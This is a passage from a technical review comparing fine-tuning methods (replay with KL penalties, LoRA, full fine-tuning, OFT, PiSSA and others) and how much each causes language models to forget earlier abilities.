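$L_{downstream}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the new data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For $L_{replay}$, they compare the next-token loss on replay text with the KL divergence from the original model to the tuned one, measured at each token of that text.

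Developers often lack the original pretraining data, but a language model can generate text resembling it. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sample replay text from the copy, without storing any old examples. In a small demonstration, they taught a model with 2 million parameters to add, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add modulo 1000. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill, while training that included generated examples of the earlier tasks kept them all.

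They then compared the main options on a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text for several epochs, stopping when the validation loss began to rise. Standard fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the web text. LoRA learned less of the mathematics and forgot more of the web text. The KL penalty, with $\lambda$ set to 10, gave the least forgetting, and it worked as well with generated text as with real pretraining text. Next-token training on replay text was slightly worse.

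This is a counterexample to the idea that LoRA forgets less because it learns less, but it is one experiment with a single run per setting. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Other studies have found that LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so the shared rate may explain why LoRA learned less, but it less easily explains why LoRA forgot more. The new data was also raw text rather than example answers, and the model was far smaller than those in most LoRA comparisons.

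### The Verilog experiment

Generating replay text is harder with a chat model, which has learned to answer prompts rather than write them. Collecting prompts that cover everything the model knows would be difficult. Marek and colleagues instead gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The model then produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code.

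They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured learning by the accuracy of its next-token predictions on unseen Verilog examples, and forgetting by its average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. They also tried replacing the model's own text with the public pretraining data of OLMo 3, a different model. The KL penalty eliminated almost all forgetting with either source. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning.

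Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training on the substitute text forces the model to learn a new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only requires its predictions to stay the same. Suppose the original model gives "big" a probability of 0.7 and "large" a probability of 0.3 for the next word, and the next word in the OLMo text is "large". The next-token loss is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20, and training reduces it by making "large" more likely, even though the prediction didn't need to change. The KL penalty at that point is zero as long as the model keeps its original probabilities, whichever word appears in the text.

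This problem goes away on average if the original model wrote the text. It would choose "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30% of the time, so at the start of training the pushes in each direction would cancel out. More generally, if $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the tuned one,

$$D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \pi_0(x) - \log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

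The first term inside the brackets doesn't depend on the tuned model, and the second is the next-token loss on text sampled from the original model. Minimising that loss therefore has the same effect, on average, as minimising the whole expression. The next-token loss is noisier because each position supplies one sampled token instead of a full set of probabilities.

Riemer and colleagues had better results with next-token training on substitute text. They fine-tuned Qwen chat models with LoRA, mixing in an open web corpus and applying a KL penalty to the fine-tuning data, and report that the combination preserved general knowledge without hindering the new task. They also describe the web text as very effective despite its different source. The two studies used different models, corpora and tasks, so it isn't clear why their results differ. On present evidence, a KL penalty is the safer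 choice for substitute text because it doesn't require the text to match what the model would have written.

Neither result shows that replay protects aligned behaviour. Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests tend to miss part of the damage from fine-tuning. Text that resembles web pages may also contain few examples of the model refusing a request, so a developer who wants to keep refusals would probably need to include harmful requests in the replay data. KL penalties can also target alignment more directly, for instance by varying with a safety score or by limiting emergent misalignment.

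### Limits of capacity and compute

A penalty can't let a model learn without forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which gives a model with 6 million parameters a capacity of 12 to 24 million bits. They pretrained models of this size mostly on English, for different lengths of time, and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English as it improved at Spanish, and changing $\lambda$ only shifted the balance between the two.

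In a related experiment, they trained each model until it reached a fixed loss on Spanish. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target, but forgetting was severe. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 epochs. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, though replay made more difference than size.

This offers another explanation for catastrophic overtraining, which Rofin and colleagues attribute to the sharper loss that comes with a falling learning rate. The two explanations could both be true, and Marek and colleagues also found less forgetting after pretraining at a high learning rate. Their capacity results matter most for small models, some of which developers now train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. However, they used model size and pretraining loss as proxies for spare capacity, and most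 of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer. It is unknown how close commercial models are to their capacity limits.

The amount of computation a penalty adds depends on its type. LaLoRA's penalty took 0.006 seconds of a training step of about 0.8 seconds. A KL penalty adds more, because the original model has to process the text as well. Riemer and colleagues put the total at 1.5 times the compute of standard fine-tuning, assuming that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass. Thinking Machines counts the backward pass of full fine-tuning as twice the forward pass, which makes the total about 1.33 times. By the same count, a KL penalty raises the compute of low-rank LoRA to 1.5 times what it is without the penalty, which is as much as full fine-tuning takes without one.

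Riemer and colleagues expect the overhead to be small with LoRA because the original and fine-tuned models share their frozen weights. That seems too optimistic, because the two models' activations differ after the first adapted layer, so the frozen matrices have to process both sets. LoRA saves memory because switching off the adapter recovers the original model. Full fine-tuning requires a second copy of the weights, which takes 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

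Replay takes extra compute to generate the text and train on it. Marek and colleagues limited this by making the replay batches a quarter the size of the new-task batches. Replay may also save time by allowing a higher learning rate. Without replay, lowering the rate reduced forgetting, but the models needed proportionally more steps to learn the same amount, and each further reduction helped less. With replay text mixed into each batch, models trained at a high rate reached the target loss sooner and forgot little, though Marek and colleagues tested this only on models with 6 million parameters.

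## Does LoRA still forget less when both methods learn equally well?

LoRA may forget less because the low rank of its updates directly protects earlier abilities. It could also forget less because it learns less, as probably happened in Pandey's BERT experiment, or because the two methods were compared at learning rates that suit full fine-tuning poorly. If low rank is the cause, LoRA should still forget less when both methods have learned the same amount at well-chosen learning rates.

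### Three ways to compare

In a *best-rate* comparison, researchers train models with each method at several learning rates, select the rate with the highest new-task score, and measure forgetting at that rate. Biderman and colleagues chose their rates this way. An *equal-fit* comparison uses runs that score about the same on the new task, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did with RoBERTa. A *frontier* comparison uses the runs at every rate to compare the two methods' Pareto frontiers.

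The choice can reverse the result, as the invented scores below illustrate. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model scores 20% on the new task and 70% on tests of earlier ability, and that each LoRA learning rate is ten times the corresponding rate for full fine-tuning.

| Learning rate | Full: new task | Full: earlier ability | LoRA: new task | LoRA: earlier ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50% | 68% | 48% | 67% |
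| Low | 58% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| High | 60% | 58% | 57% | 63% |
| Highest | 57% | 52% | 55% | 56% |

Both methods get their best new-task score at the high learning rate, where full fine-tuning loses 12 points of earlier ability and LoRA loses 7. In the best-rate comparison, LoRA learns slightly less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning does better in the frontier comparison, because each LoRA run has a full fine-tuning run that beats it on both scores. For example, LoRA at the high rate scores 57% and 63%, while full fine-tuning at the low rate scores 58% and 66%.

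The result of an equal-fit comparison depends on which full fine-tuning run is compared with LoRA. Full fine-tuning at the highest learning rate matches LoRA's 57% on the new task but retains 11 points less than LoRA. Full fine-tuning at the low learning rate also comes close to that score and retains 3 points more than LoRA. Matching new-task scores therefore makes a comparison fair only if the researchers have also looked for the run of each method that forgets least at that score.

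The frontier comparison favours whichever method has more runs, because extra runs can extend a frontier but never shrink it, and some runs will be on it by luck. It also shows only what a developer could achieve by measuring retention in every run. A developer who tunes by new-task score alone will end up with the best-rate result, and for them LoRA might still be the safer choice.

### Full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser

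Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, plotted these frontiers for several optimisers and for LoRA. They pretrained two small GPT-2-style models (about 123 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and one with Muon, which rescales each update to a weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. They then fine-tuned both models on maths, instruction following and code. They measured forgetting by the loss on held-out web text and learning by the loss on held-out examples of the new task.

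In full fine-tuning, the optimiser used for pretraining gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on all three tasks, whichever optimiser that was. SGD, a simpler optimiser that doesn't adapt the step size to each weight, learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot far more for the same amount learned.

They then compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank protected the model.

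The result was similar for Llama-2-7B after one epoch on MetaMathQA, the maths questions that Biderman and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, and four for LoRA, from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Every 500 steps, they measured average benchmark accuracy instead of loss. Full fine-tuning with AdamW had a better frontier than LoRA at rank 16, 64 or 256. LoRA usually needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and its range here was only five times higher, so the sweep tested LoRA fairly at low learning rates.

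The same runs reproduced the earlier advantage for LoRA. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods, each at the learning rate that gave its best maths score, LoRA scored lower on maths and higher on the general tests. At smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Liu and colleagues conclude that their findings are compatible with those of Biderman and colleagues.

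That is convincing for maths, but LoRA's large advantage in Biderman and colleagues' experiments was on code. Liu and colleagues list LoRA learning rates only for the maths data, so their comparison with LoRA doesn't appear to cover code. Whether a lower learning rate would let full fine-tuning match LoRA on code is still unknown.

### Why the optimiser might matter

Liu and colleagues' explanation starts with an approximation. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that a layer receives when the model reads pretraining text, and let $\Delta W$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's weights. If pretraining ended near a minimum of its loss, the forgetting caused by this layer is roughly proportional to

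$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W x \rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is half the average squared change in the layer's output on pretraining text. A large change to the weights may cause little forgetting if it hardly affects that output.

Adam tends to move every weight by a similar amount. If no entry of $\Delta W$ is larger than $\delta$ in magnitude, no output can change by more than $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values in $x$. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01. If $x$ has a single nonzero entry of 1, each output can change by at most 0.01. If $x$ instead has 100 entries of 0.1, its Euclidean length is still 1, but the absolute values add up to 10 and an output could change by 0.1. Adam's updates are therefore less harmful when a layer's inputs are sparse, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero.

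Liu and colleagues argue that pretraining with Adam also makes the inputs sparse, because Adam's limit on each weight acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute values. They measured sparser inputs in models trained with AdamW than in models trained with Muon. Muon limits how much an update can stretch an input of a given length, which suits inputs that are spread more evenly. Each optimiser would then produce a model that its own updates disturb less.

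With LoRA, Adam limits the steps in $A$ and $B$, but it doesn't limit the entries of their product in the same way. Liu and colleagues infer that LoRA can't produce the best kind of update for a model pretrained with either optimiser. Their theorem compares optimisers and assumes that the new-task loss changes linearly with the weights. It doesn't show how much worse LoRA should be, so the theory supports their finding about optimisers better than their finding about LoRA.

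Even the finding about optimisers may not hold generally. O'Neill and colleagues' models followed general instructions better after fine-tuning with Muon, but the original developers probably pretrained them with AdamW. If so, optimiser consistency should have favoured AdamW.

### Translation, and the size of the shift

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, found comparable forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using two datasets of translations between English and other languages, then tested translation directions missing from the training data. One dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs covering Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, and the other had 54 million covering Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. LoRA had rank 8 and adapted the attention and feedforward layers.

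They suggest that LoRA had no advantage because the model could already translate, so the task required a smaller shift than learning code or maths. The difference between code and maths in Biderman and colleagues' results fits this explanation.

The two methods may have been equal only because neither had to change the model much, but other results fit this explanation less well. A gap should then have opened on the larger dataset, where all the models forgot more, yet the methods were still comparable there. This isn't a decisive test, because more data doesn't make translation less familiar. Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa tasks mostly involved classifying ordinary English sentences, which also seems a modest shift, and LoRA did forget less on those.

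The training data may better explain some of the loss. A model trained on German to English and English to Czech, but never German to Czech, can learn that German input should always produce English output. Liu and Niehues saw a severe case when they trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA on the smaller dataset. The share of outputs in the correct language fell from 85.1% to 22.1% for untrained pairings of the training languages. When they wrote the training instructions in the target language instead of English, the share was 82.0%, and translation quality was better than before fine-tuning. Any method that learns the examples well could learn such a false rule, whatever the rank of its update.

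The learning rates also make the comparison hard to interpret. Liu and Niehues used $10^{-4}$ for full fine-tuning and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for LoRA, and did not describe a sweep. The rate for full fine-tuning is the highest that either Joshi and colleagues or Liu, Wang and Zhang tried on a model of this size. A lower rate might have put full fine-tuning ahead. LoRA may also have learned less from the 54 million sentence pairs, because at rank 8 it has only about 20 million trainable parameters.

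### Weighing the equal-fit evidence

The strongest evidence for LoRA is Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment, because weaker learning can't easily explain why LoRA forgot less. But they ran full fine-tuning at only one learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how little full fine-tuning could have forgotten at the same accuracy. Forgetting varied widely in their LoRA sweep, and it might have varied as widely in a sweep of full fine-tuning.

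Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, found no clear evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn about equally well. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the benchmark questions it had answered wrongly, then counted how many of its previously correct answers it lost. LoRA at rank 16 learned about as many new answers as full fine-tuning. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the model lost 20.1% of its previously correct answers with LoRA and 21.4% with full fine-tuning. On medical exam questions, it lost 50.4% with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. They measured learning on the training questions themselves, so memorised answers counted as learning. They also used SGD, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning with Adam.

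The RoBERTa and GPT-2 experiments both used models with roughly 125 million parameters and measured forgetting as loss on text like that used in pretraining, so neither model size nor the measure of forgetting explains why their results disagree. Their differences include the task (choosing a label or writing out a solution), the type of model, and the range of learning rates for full fine-tuning. The learning rates seem the most likely cause, given how much they changed forgetting within each study. For 7-billion-parameter models, the choice between code and maths may matter more. Multiple-choice tests and translation scores also measure different abilities, so equal forgetting on one needn't mean equal forgetting on the other.

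There is also some evidence that low rank isn't what protects against forgetting. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that LoRA often concentrates its update in fewer directions than its rank allows. A penalty that spread the update more evenly lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text at every tested rank of at least 16, in three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that how widely updates were spread didn't account for the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues' maths experiment is another counterexample, because LoRA learned less and forgot more, though the experiment used one learning rate for every method.

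On present evidence, LoRA does not generally forget less than full fine-tuning when researchers tune full fine-tuning for retention as well as learning. Code is the main case where LoRA might still forget less.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would compare the learning-forgetting frontiers of both methods on code, maths and a more familiar task, using the same model. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model would be suitable because its pretraining data is public, so researchers could measure forgetting on the text it learned from. Fine-tuning would use the same optimiser as pretraining. Testing full fine-tuning and LoRA at three ranks, with five learning rates for each and three seeds per learning rate, would take 180 runs across the three tasks.

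Both methods would need equally wide ranges of learning rates and the same number of checkpoints. Researchers should choose the frontier on one set of test questions and report its scores on another, to limit the effect of lucky runs. They should also measure open-ended writing and refusal of harmful requests, since none of the comparisons above tested refusals.

If low rank protects a model from forgetting, LoRA should forget less than full fine-tuning whenever both have learned equally well, and the lowest ranks should forget the least. If the earlier results came instead from the choice of learning rate, LoRA's advantage should disappear on code as well.

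## Do newer parameter-efficient methods improve on plain LoRA?

Other kinds of small update might protect a model's earlier abilities even if low rank alone doesn't. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to LoRA, some meant to learn more and others to forget less. They differ mainly in which part of a weight matrix they train and what values they start from.

### What each method trains

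Plain LoRA adds $sBA$ to the frozen matrix $W$, where $s = \alpha/r$. DoRA treats the length and direction of each row of the matrix separately. The row (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA computes

$$W' = \mathrm{diag}(m)\,\mathcal{N}(W + sBA)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ rescales every row to length 1 and the trained vector $m$ sets the new lengths. The model can then strengthen a row without turning it, or turn it without strengthening it. The argument for DoRA is mostly that this makes training easier, not that the model forgets less.

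PiSSA and MiLoRA keep LoRA's product but start it somewhere else. Both move $r$ of the matrix's singular components into $B$ and $A$ and freeze the rest:

$$W' = (W - sB_0A_0) + sBA$$

$B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values of $B$ and $A$, so $BA$ and $B_0A_0$ cancel at first and training begins from the original model. PiSSA takes these starting values from the $r$ strongest components of the weight matrix, and MiLoRA takes them from the $r$ weakest. If a matrix has components with strengths 10, 5 and 1, PiSSA at rank 1 trains the component with strength 10, and MiLoRA trains the one with strength 1.

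The stability argument favours MiLoRA, because it freezes the strongest components, which probably matter most to what the model already does. But this only fixes where training starts, and nothing stops MiLoRA's update from moving into the strong directions later. KeepLoRA does prevent this, by keeping the update away from the principal directions throughout training. (Chavan and colleagues' Subspace Tuning applies a similar restriction to full fine-tuning.)

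Orthogonal fine-tuning, or OFT, multiplies the matrix instead of adding to it:

$$W' = WR$$

$R$ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the layer's input without stretching it. It consists of blocks along the diagonal, each rotating one group of inputs. OFT builds each block from a trained matrix $Q_j$:

$$R_j = (I + Q_j)(I - Q_j)^{-1}$$

$Q_j$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. For a block of two inputs, $Q_j$ has one free number, $q$, and $R_j$ rotates the pair by $2\arctan q$. The rotation is zero when $q = 0$, about 11 degrees when $q = 0.1$, and 90 degrees when $q = 1$.

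Rotating the input doesn't change the singular values of $W$, the lengths of its rows or the angles between them. OFT's developers argue that preserving this geometry helps preserve pretrained knowledge. But the rotation does change the layer's outputs. For example, after a 90-degree rotation, a layer with two inputs responds to (1, 0) as it used to respond to (0, 1). A related method, Householder reflection adaptation (HRA), builds $R$ from a series of reflections.

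VeRA and IA³ train very few parameters. VeRA freezes two random matrices, which its layers share, and trains only vectors that scale them. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 256, it trains 4,352 parameters where LoRA trains 2,097,152. IA³ trains only vectors that scale some of the model's activations. Training so few parameters should limit the damage fine-tuning can do, but it may also limit how much the model can learn.

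### Accuracy on the new task

Papers on newer methods have reported large gains. The PiSSA paper reported about 10% higher accuracy than LoRA on GSM8K, and the DoRA paper reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning. *Learning Rate Matters*, which cites both figures, tested whether such gains remain when every method has a well-chosen learning rate. Most published comparisons had not ensured this.

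One study compared LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA, MiLoRA and DoRA. On Qwen3-0.6B trained on maths, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. On Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the study tested four of the variants, and the gap between the best and worst method ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points. A badly chosen learning rate can produce far larger differences, as it did for Gemma-3-1B on maths.

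| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA leads LoRA by nearly 4 points at the lowest of these rates and trails it by more than 4 points at the highest. With each method at its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points.

The study attributes the differences in best learning rate to differences in sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. At the start of training, PiSSA's sharpness was about ten times LoRA's in the attention matrices examined, and its best learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B was a tenth of LoRA's.

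The starting values make such a difference plausible, because they make the same learning rate change the model faster under PiSSA. Suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, $b$ and $a$, and one training step adds 0.01 to each. LoRA might start with $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, so the product rises from 0 to 0.0101. PiSSA might start with both at 3, so the product rises from 9 to 9.0601, an increase about six times as large.

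Sharpness only roughly predicts the best learning rate. Two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, had up to 100 times LoRA's sharpness but needed learning rates only about 18 times lower. The sharpness measurements come from the start of training, so they can't explain differences between LoRA and DoRA, which begin from the same point.

Some small differences depended on rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA in maths by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 or less and led slightly at rank 128 and above, while DoRA's largest lead over LoRA was 1.1 points, at rank 8. Someone who cares only about accuracy on the new task has little reason to replace LoRA. A method could still match LoRA's accuracy and forget less, but the study didn't test this.

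### PEFT-Arena's case for orthogonal fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues did measure forgetting, and concluded that OFT gives the best balance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 worked maths solutions and, separately, on 23,000 medical examples, for four epochs each. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points, with LoRA and its variants at rank 8. The "general" columns show the average change across the paper's three tests of earlier ability.

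| Method | Trained parameters | Maths: task | Maths: general | Medicine: task | Medicine: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.61 billion | +15.33 | −12.74 | +7.27 | −12.56 |
| OFT | 17.55 million | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
| LoRA | 20.19 million | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| DoRA | 21.58 million | +7.03 | −6.72 | +1.69 | −10.91 |
| MiLoRA | 20.19 million | +7.30 | −9.35 | +0.48 | −11.09 |
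| PiSSA | 20.19 million | +9.23 | −22.19 | −20.19 | −28.92 |
| KeepLoRA | 20.19 million | +5.23 | −3.22 | −0.76 | +0.12 |

On maths, OFT learned more than LoRA and lost about a third as much general ability. KeepLoRA also retained more general ability than LoRA but learned less on both tasks. VeRA left the model's general ability almost unchanged and gained 4.13 points in maths, but its medical score fell by 17.85 points. IA³ improved neither task on this model.

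To explain OFT's result, Huang and colleagues compared each model's activations on general questions before and after fine-tuning. They removed any change that a single rotation could account for and measured the remaining distortion. In one representative set of modules, this distortion averaged 0.13 for OFT, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.44 for PiSSA. Across methods and modules, it had a correlation of 0.71 with forgetting. This fits the argument for OFT but doesn't establish it, because anything that badly damages a model's answers is likely to distort its activations too.

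The comparison has two obvious weaknesses. Every parameter-efficient method used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and each result comes from a single run. (Some of the researchers also helped to develop OFT, so independent tests are particularly useful.)

The learning rate was clearly wrong for some methods. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths lowered its maths score from about 28% to 24% with LoRA and to less than 1% with PiSSA. When fine-tuning makes a model worse at the task it was trained on, the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with suitable settings.

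Even OFT changed the model more than necessary. When Huang and colleagues scaled down the rotations in the finished Qwen maths model, using a uniform factor of 0.4, the maths score rose from 46.93% to 48.10% and the general score from 44.37% to 47.53%. They saw a similar overshoot with other methods, and found that stopping training earlier didn't give the same trade-off as shrinking the final update. A lower learning rate might, but they didn't try one.

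Some of the apparent forgetting may be a failure to answer in the expected form. After medical training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 17.1% on WinoGrande with full fine-tuning, 15.2% with OFT and 15.6% with LoRA. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the models must often have given no usable answer. The three main general tests allowed a context of only 1,024 tokens, which might also have cut off answers from models that had learned to reason at length. Users would still notice either problem, but neither means that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

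### Six methods with tuned learning rates

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, addressed both weaknesses and found no consistent advantage for OFT. They compared LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, OFT and HRA on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training for one epoch on 20,000 examples of maths or code. They trained each method at five learning rates, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, with three seeds per rate. They chose the rate by accuracy on separate maths problems or by loss on separate code examples, and measured forgetting as the rise in next-token loss on 200 Wikipedia articles.

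The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on code. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems with stricter tests than the original versions.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss on Wikipedia (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6% | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8% | 54.1% | 0.023 |
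| OFT | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

LoRA caused the least forgetting, and PiSSA caused four times as much. PiSSA scored highest on HumanEval+, 3.5 points above LoRA (about six of the 164 problems), but lowest of the six methods on MBPP+. All the losses are small, since a rise of 0.043 nats lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 4% in relative terms.

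The eight language settings were three adapter sizes for maths and one for code, on each of the two models. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in six of them. OFT had more forgetting than LoRA in six, though it had the least on Llama maths at the largest adapter size. DoRA had a higher average score than LoRA on both coding tests for both models and in two of the six maths settings, but most of these gains were too small to be convincing given the variation between seeds.

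LoRA did worst in one setting, Qwen maths at rank 7. Choosing the learning rate by accuracy on the practice problems gave $10^{-3}$, and the loss on Wikipedia rose by 0.024 nats. At rank 14, the same procedure gave $10^{-5}$, and the loss rose by only 0.002 nats, with almost the same test accuracy (83.2%, against 83.1%). Joshi and colleagues describe this danger of choosing a learning rate by the new task alone, which can obscure the differences between methods.

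PiSSA did poorly whether methods were compared at the same settings or across all settings. When Li and colleagues compared all six methods at the same learning rate and size, PiSSA caused the most forgetting in all 39 complete comparisons. Those comparisons are somewhat unfair because PiSSA changes faster at a given learning rate. However, PiSSA also contributed no points to the Pareto frontier for maths on either model, which drew on every learning rate and size. LoRA and DoRA appeared on that frontier repeatedly, and OFT supplied many of the points for Llama.

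### Does preserving the geometry matter?

OFT's main argument assumes that methods without its restriction disturb the singular values of the weight matrices. Li and colleagues show why LoRA may barely disturb them either. If $E$ is a small change to a matrix with singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, the $i$-th singular value changes by about

$$u_i^\top E\, v_i$$

A 4096 by 4096 matrix can change in nearly 16.8 million independent ways, but to a first approximation only 4,096 of them alter its singular values. On average, the part of a small random change that alters the singular values therefore accounts for 1/4096 of the change's squared size, which makes that part about 1/64, or 1.6%, as large as the whole change. The rest alters the singular vectors.

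Trained updates aren't random, but they still changed the singular values much less than the weights. At the largest size on Llama, the change in singular values was 3 to 4% as large as the change in the weights for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and 11% for MiLoRA. When Li and colleagues restored the original singular values and kept the new directions, maths accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points in any of the 108 language models they edited. LoRA had therefore learned the task almost entirely by changing directions, as OFT does by design.

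Preserving the geometry more closely didn't guarantee better retention. In the largest Llama maths models, PiSSA changed the angles between rows less than LoRA did, but the PiSSA models forgot more with every seed. The OFT software only approximates rotations, but in the language models the result was never more than about 0.15% away from a true rotation, so a failure to keep the matrices orthogonal doesn't explain OFT's lack of advantage.

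### Restoring the dominant components

If the new directions cause the forgetting, it should be possible to find out which ones matter. Li and colleagues divided each matrix's singular components into thirds by their original strength: dominant, intermediate and trailing. They then restored one third at a time:

$$W_{restored} = \sum_{i \in G} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + \sum_{i \notin G} \sigma_i\, \tilde u_i \tilde v_i^\top$$

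$G$ is the third being restored. The terms $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ come from the original matrix, and $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ come from the tuned one.

Restoring the dominant third reduced forgetting in all 108 models, and in 106 of them it reduced forgetting more than restoring either of the other thirds did. The size of the edit doesn't fully explain this. In 14 of the 36 combinations of model, method and size, restoring the dominant third reduced forgetting most on average even though restoring one of the other thirds changed the weights more.

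This also held for MiLoRA, although it starts from the weakest components. In its largest Llama model, restoring the dominant third removed about half the forgetting, so starting in the weak directions evidently didn't confine the damage to them. This fits reasonably well with Shuttleworth and colleagues' intruder dimensions, which are also changes among a matrix's strongest directions.

The same edit often removed what the model had learned. On the largest Llama models, it lowered maths accuracy by 27 points for LoRA and 19 for OFT, but only 6 for MiLoRA. On the largest Qwen models, LoRA lost 1 point, though at rank 14 it lost 50. Protecting the dominant directions can therefore reduce forgetting, but the amount of learning lost varies widely. This loss may be why KeepLoRA, which avoids those directions, learned less than LoRA in PEFT-Arena.

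The accuracy figures need some caution because fine-tuning probably taught the models partly how to write an answer that the scoring program could read. PiSSA's changes lie mostly in the dominant third, so restoring that third gives back something close to the original model. With both Qwen and Llama, the restored model scored almost zero on maths, even though the original models can presumably solve some of these problems.

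### Why the two studies disagree about OFT

OFT's best result in PEFT-Arena may be exaggerated, because each setting was run only once. When Qwen was fine-tuned on maths, OFT with a block size of 32 lost 2.60 points of general ability. A block size of 16 trained half as many parameters and learned less, yet lost 4.39 points, and a block size of 64 lost 11.00. There is no obvious reason why the middle size should cause the least forgetting, so luck probably contributed.

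However, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it should have favoured LoRA about as often as OFT. Huang and colleagues trained both methods at four roughly matched sizes, on two tasks and two models. OFT kept more general ability in 14 of the 16 pairs, and in most of them it also learned more.

PEFT-Arena's shared learning rate could produce a consistent bias, and may have done so on Qwen. When Li and colleagues tuned learning rates for Qwen on maths, they selected $10^{-4}$ or $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for OFT at every size, but $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA at the two higher ranks. PEFT-Arena's rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ is within the OFT range but about 7 to 20 times those LoRA rates.

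Learning rate explains less on Llama. The tuned rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for both LoRA and OFT in three cases, namely code and maths at the two smaller sizes. LoRA forgot less than OFT in all three, whereas PEFT-Arena usually found the opposite on its own Llama model.

Three other differences between the studies could explain the rest of the disagreement. PEFT-Arena's Llama model was smaller and had already been trained to follow instructions. It was also fine-tuned much more heavily, for four epochs on answers of up to 8,192 tokens, while Li and colleagues trained for one epoch and cut maths examples off at 768 tokens. OFT might have an advantage only after fine-tuning has changed the model a good deal.

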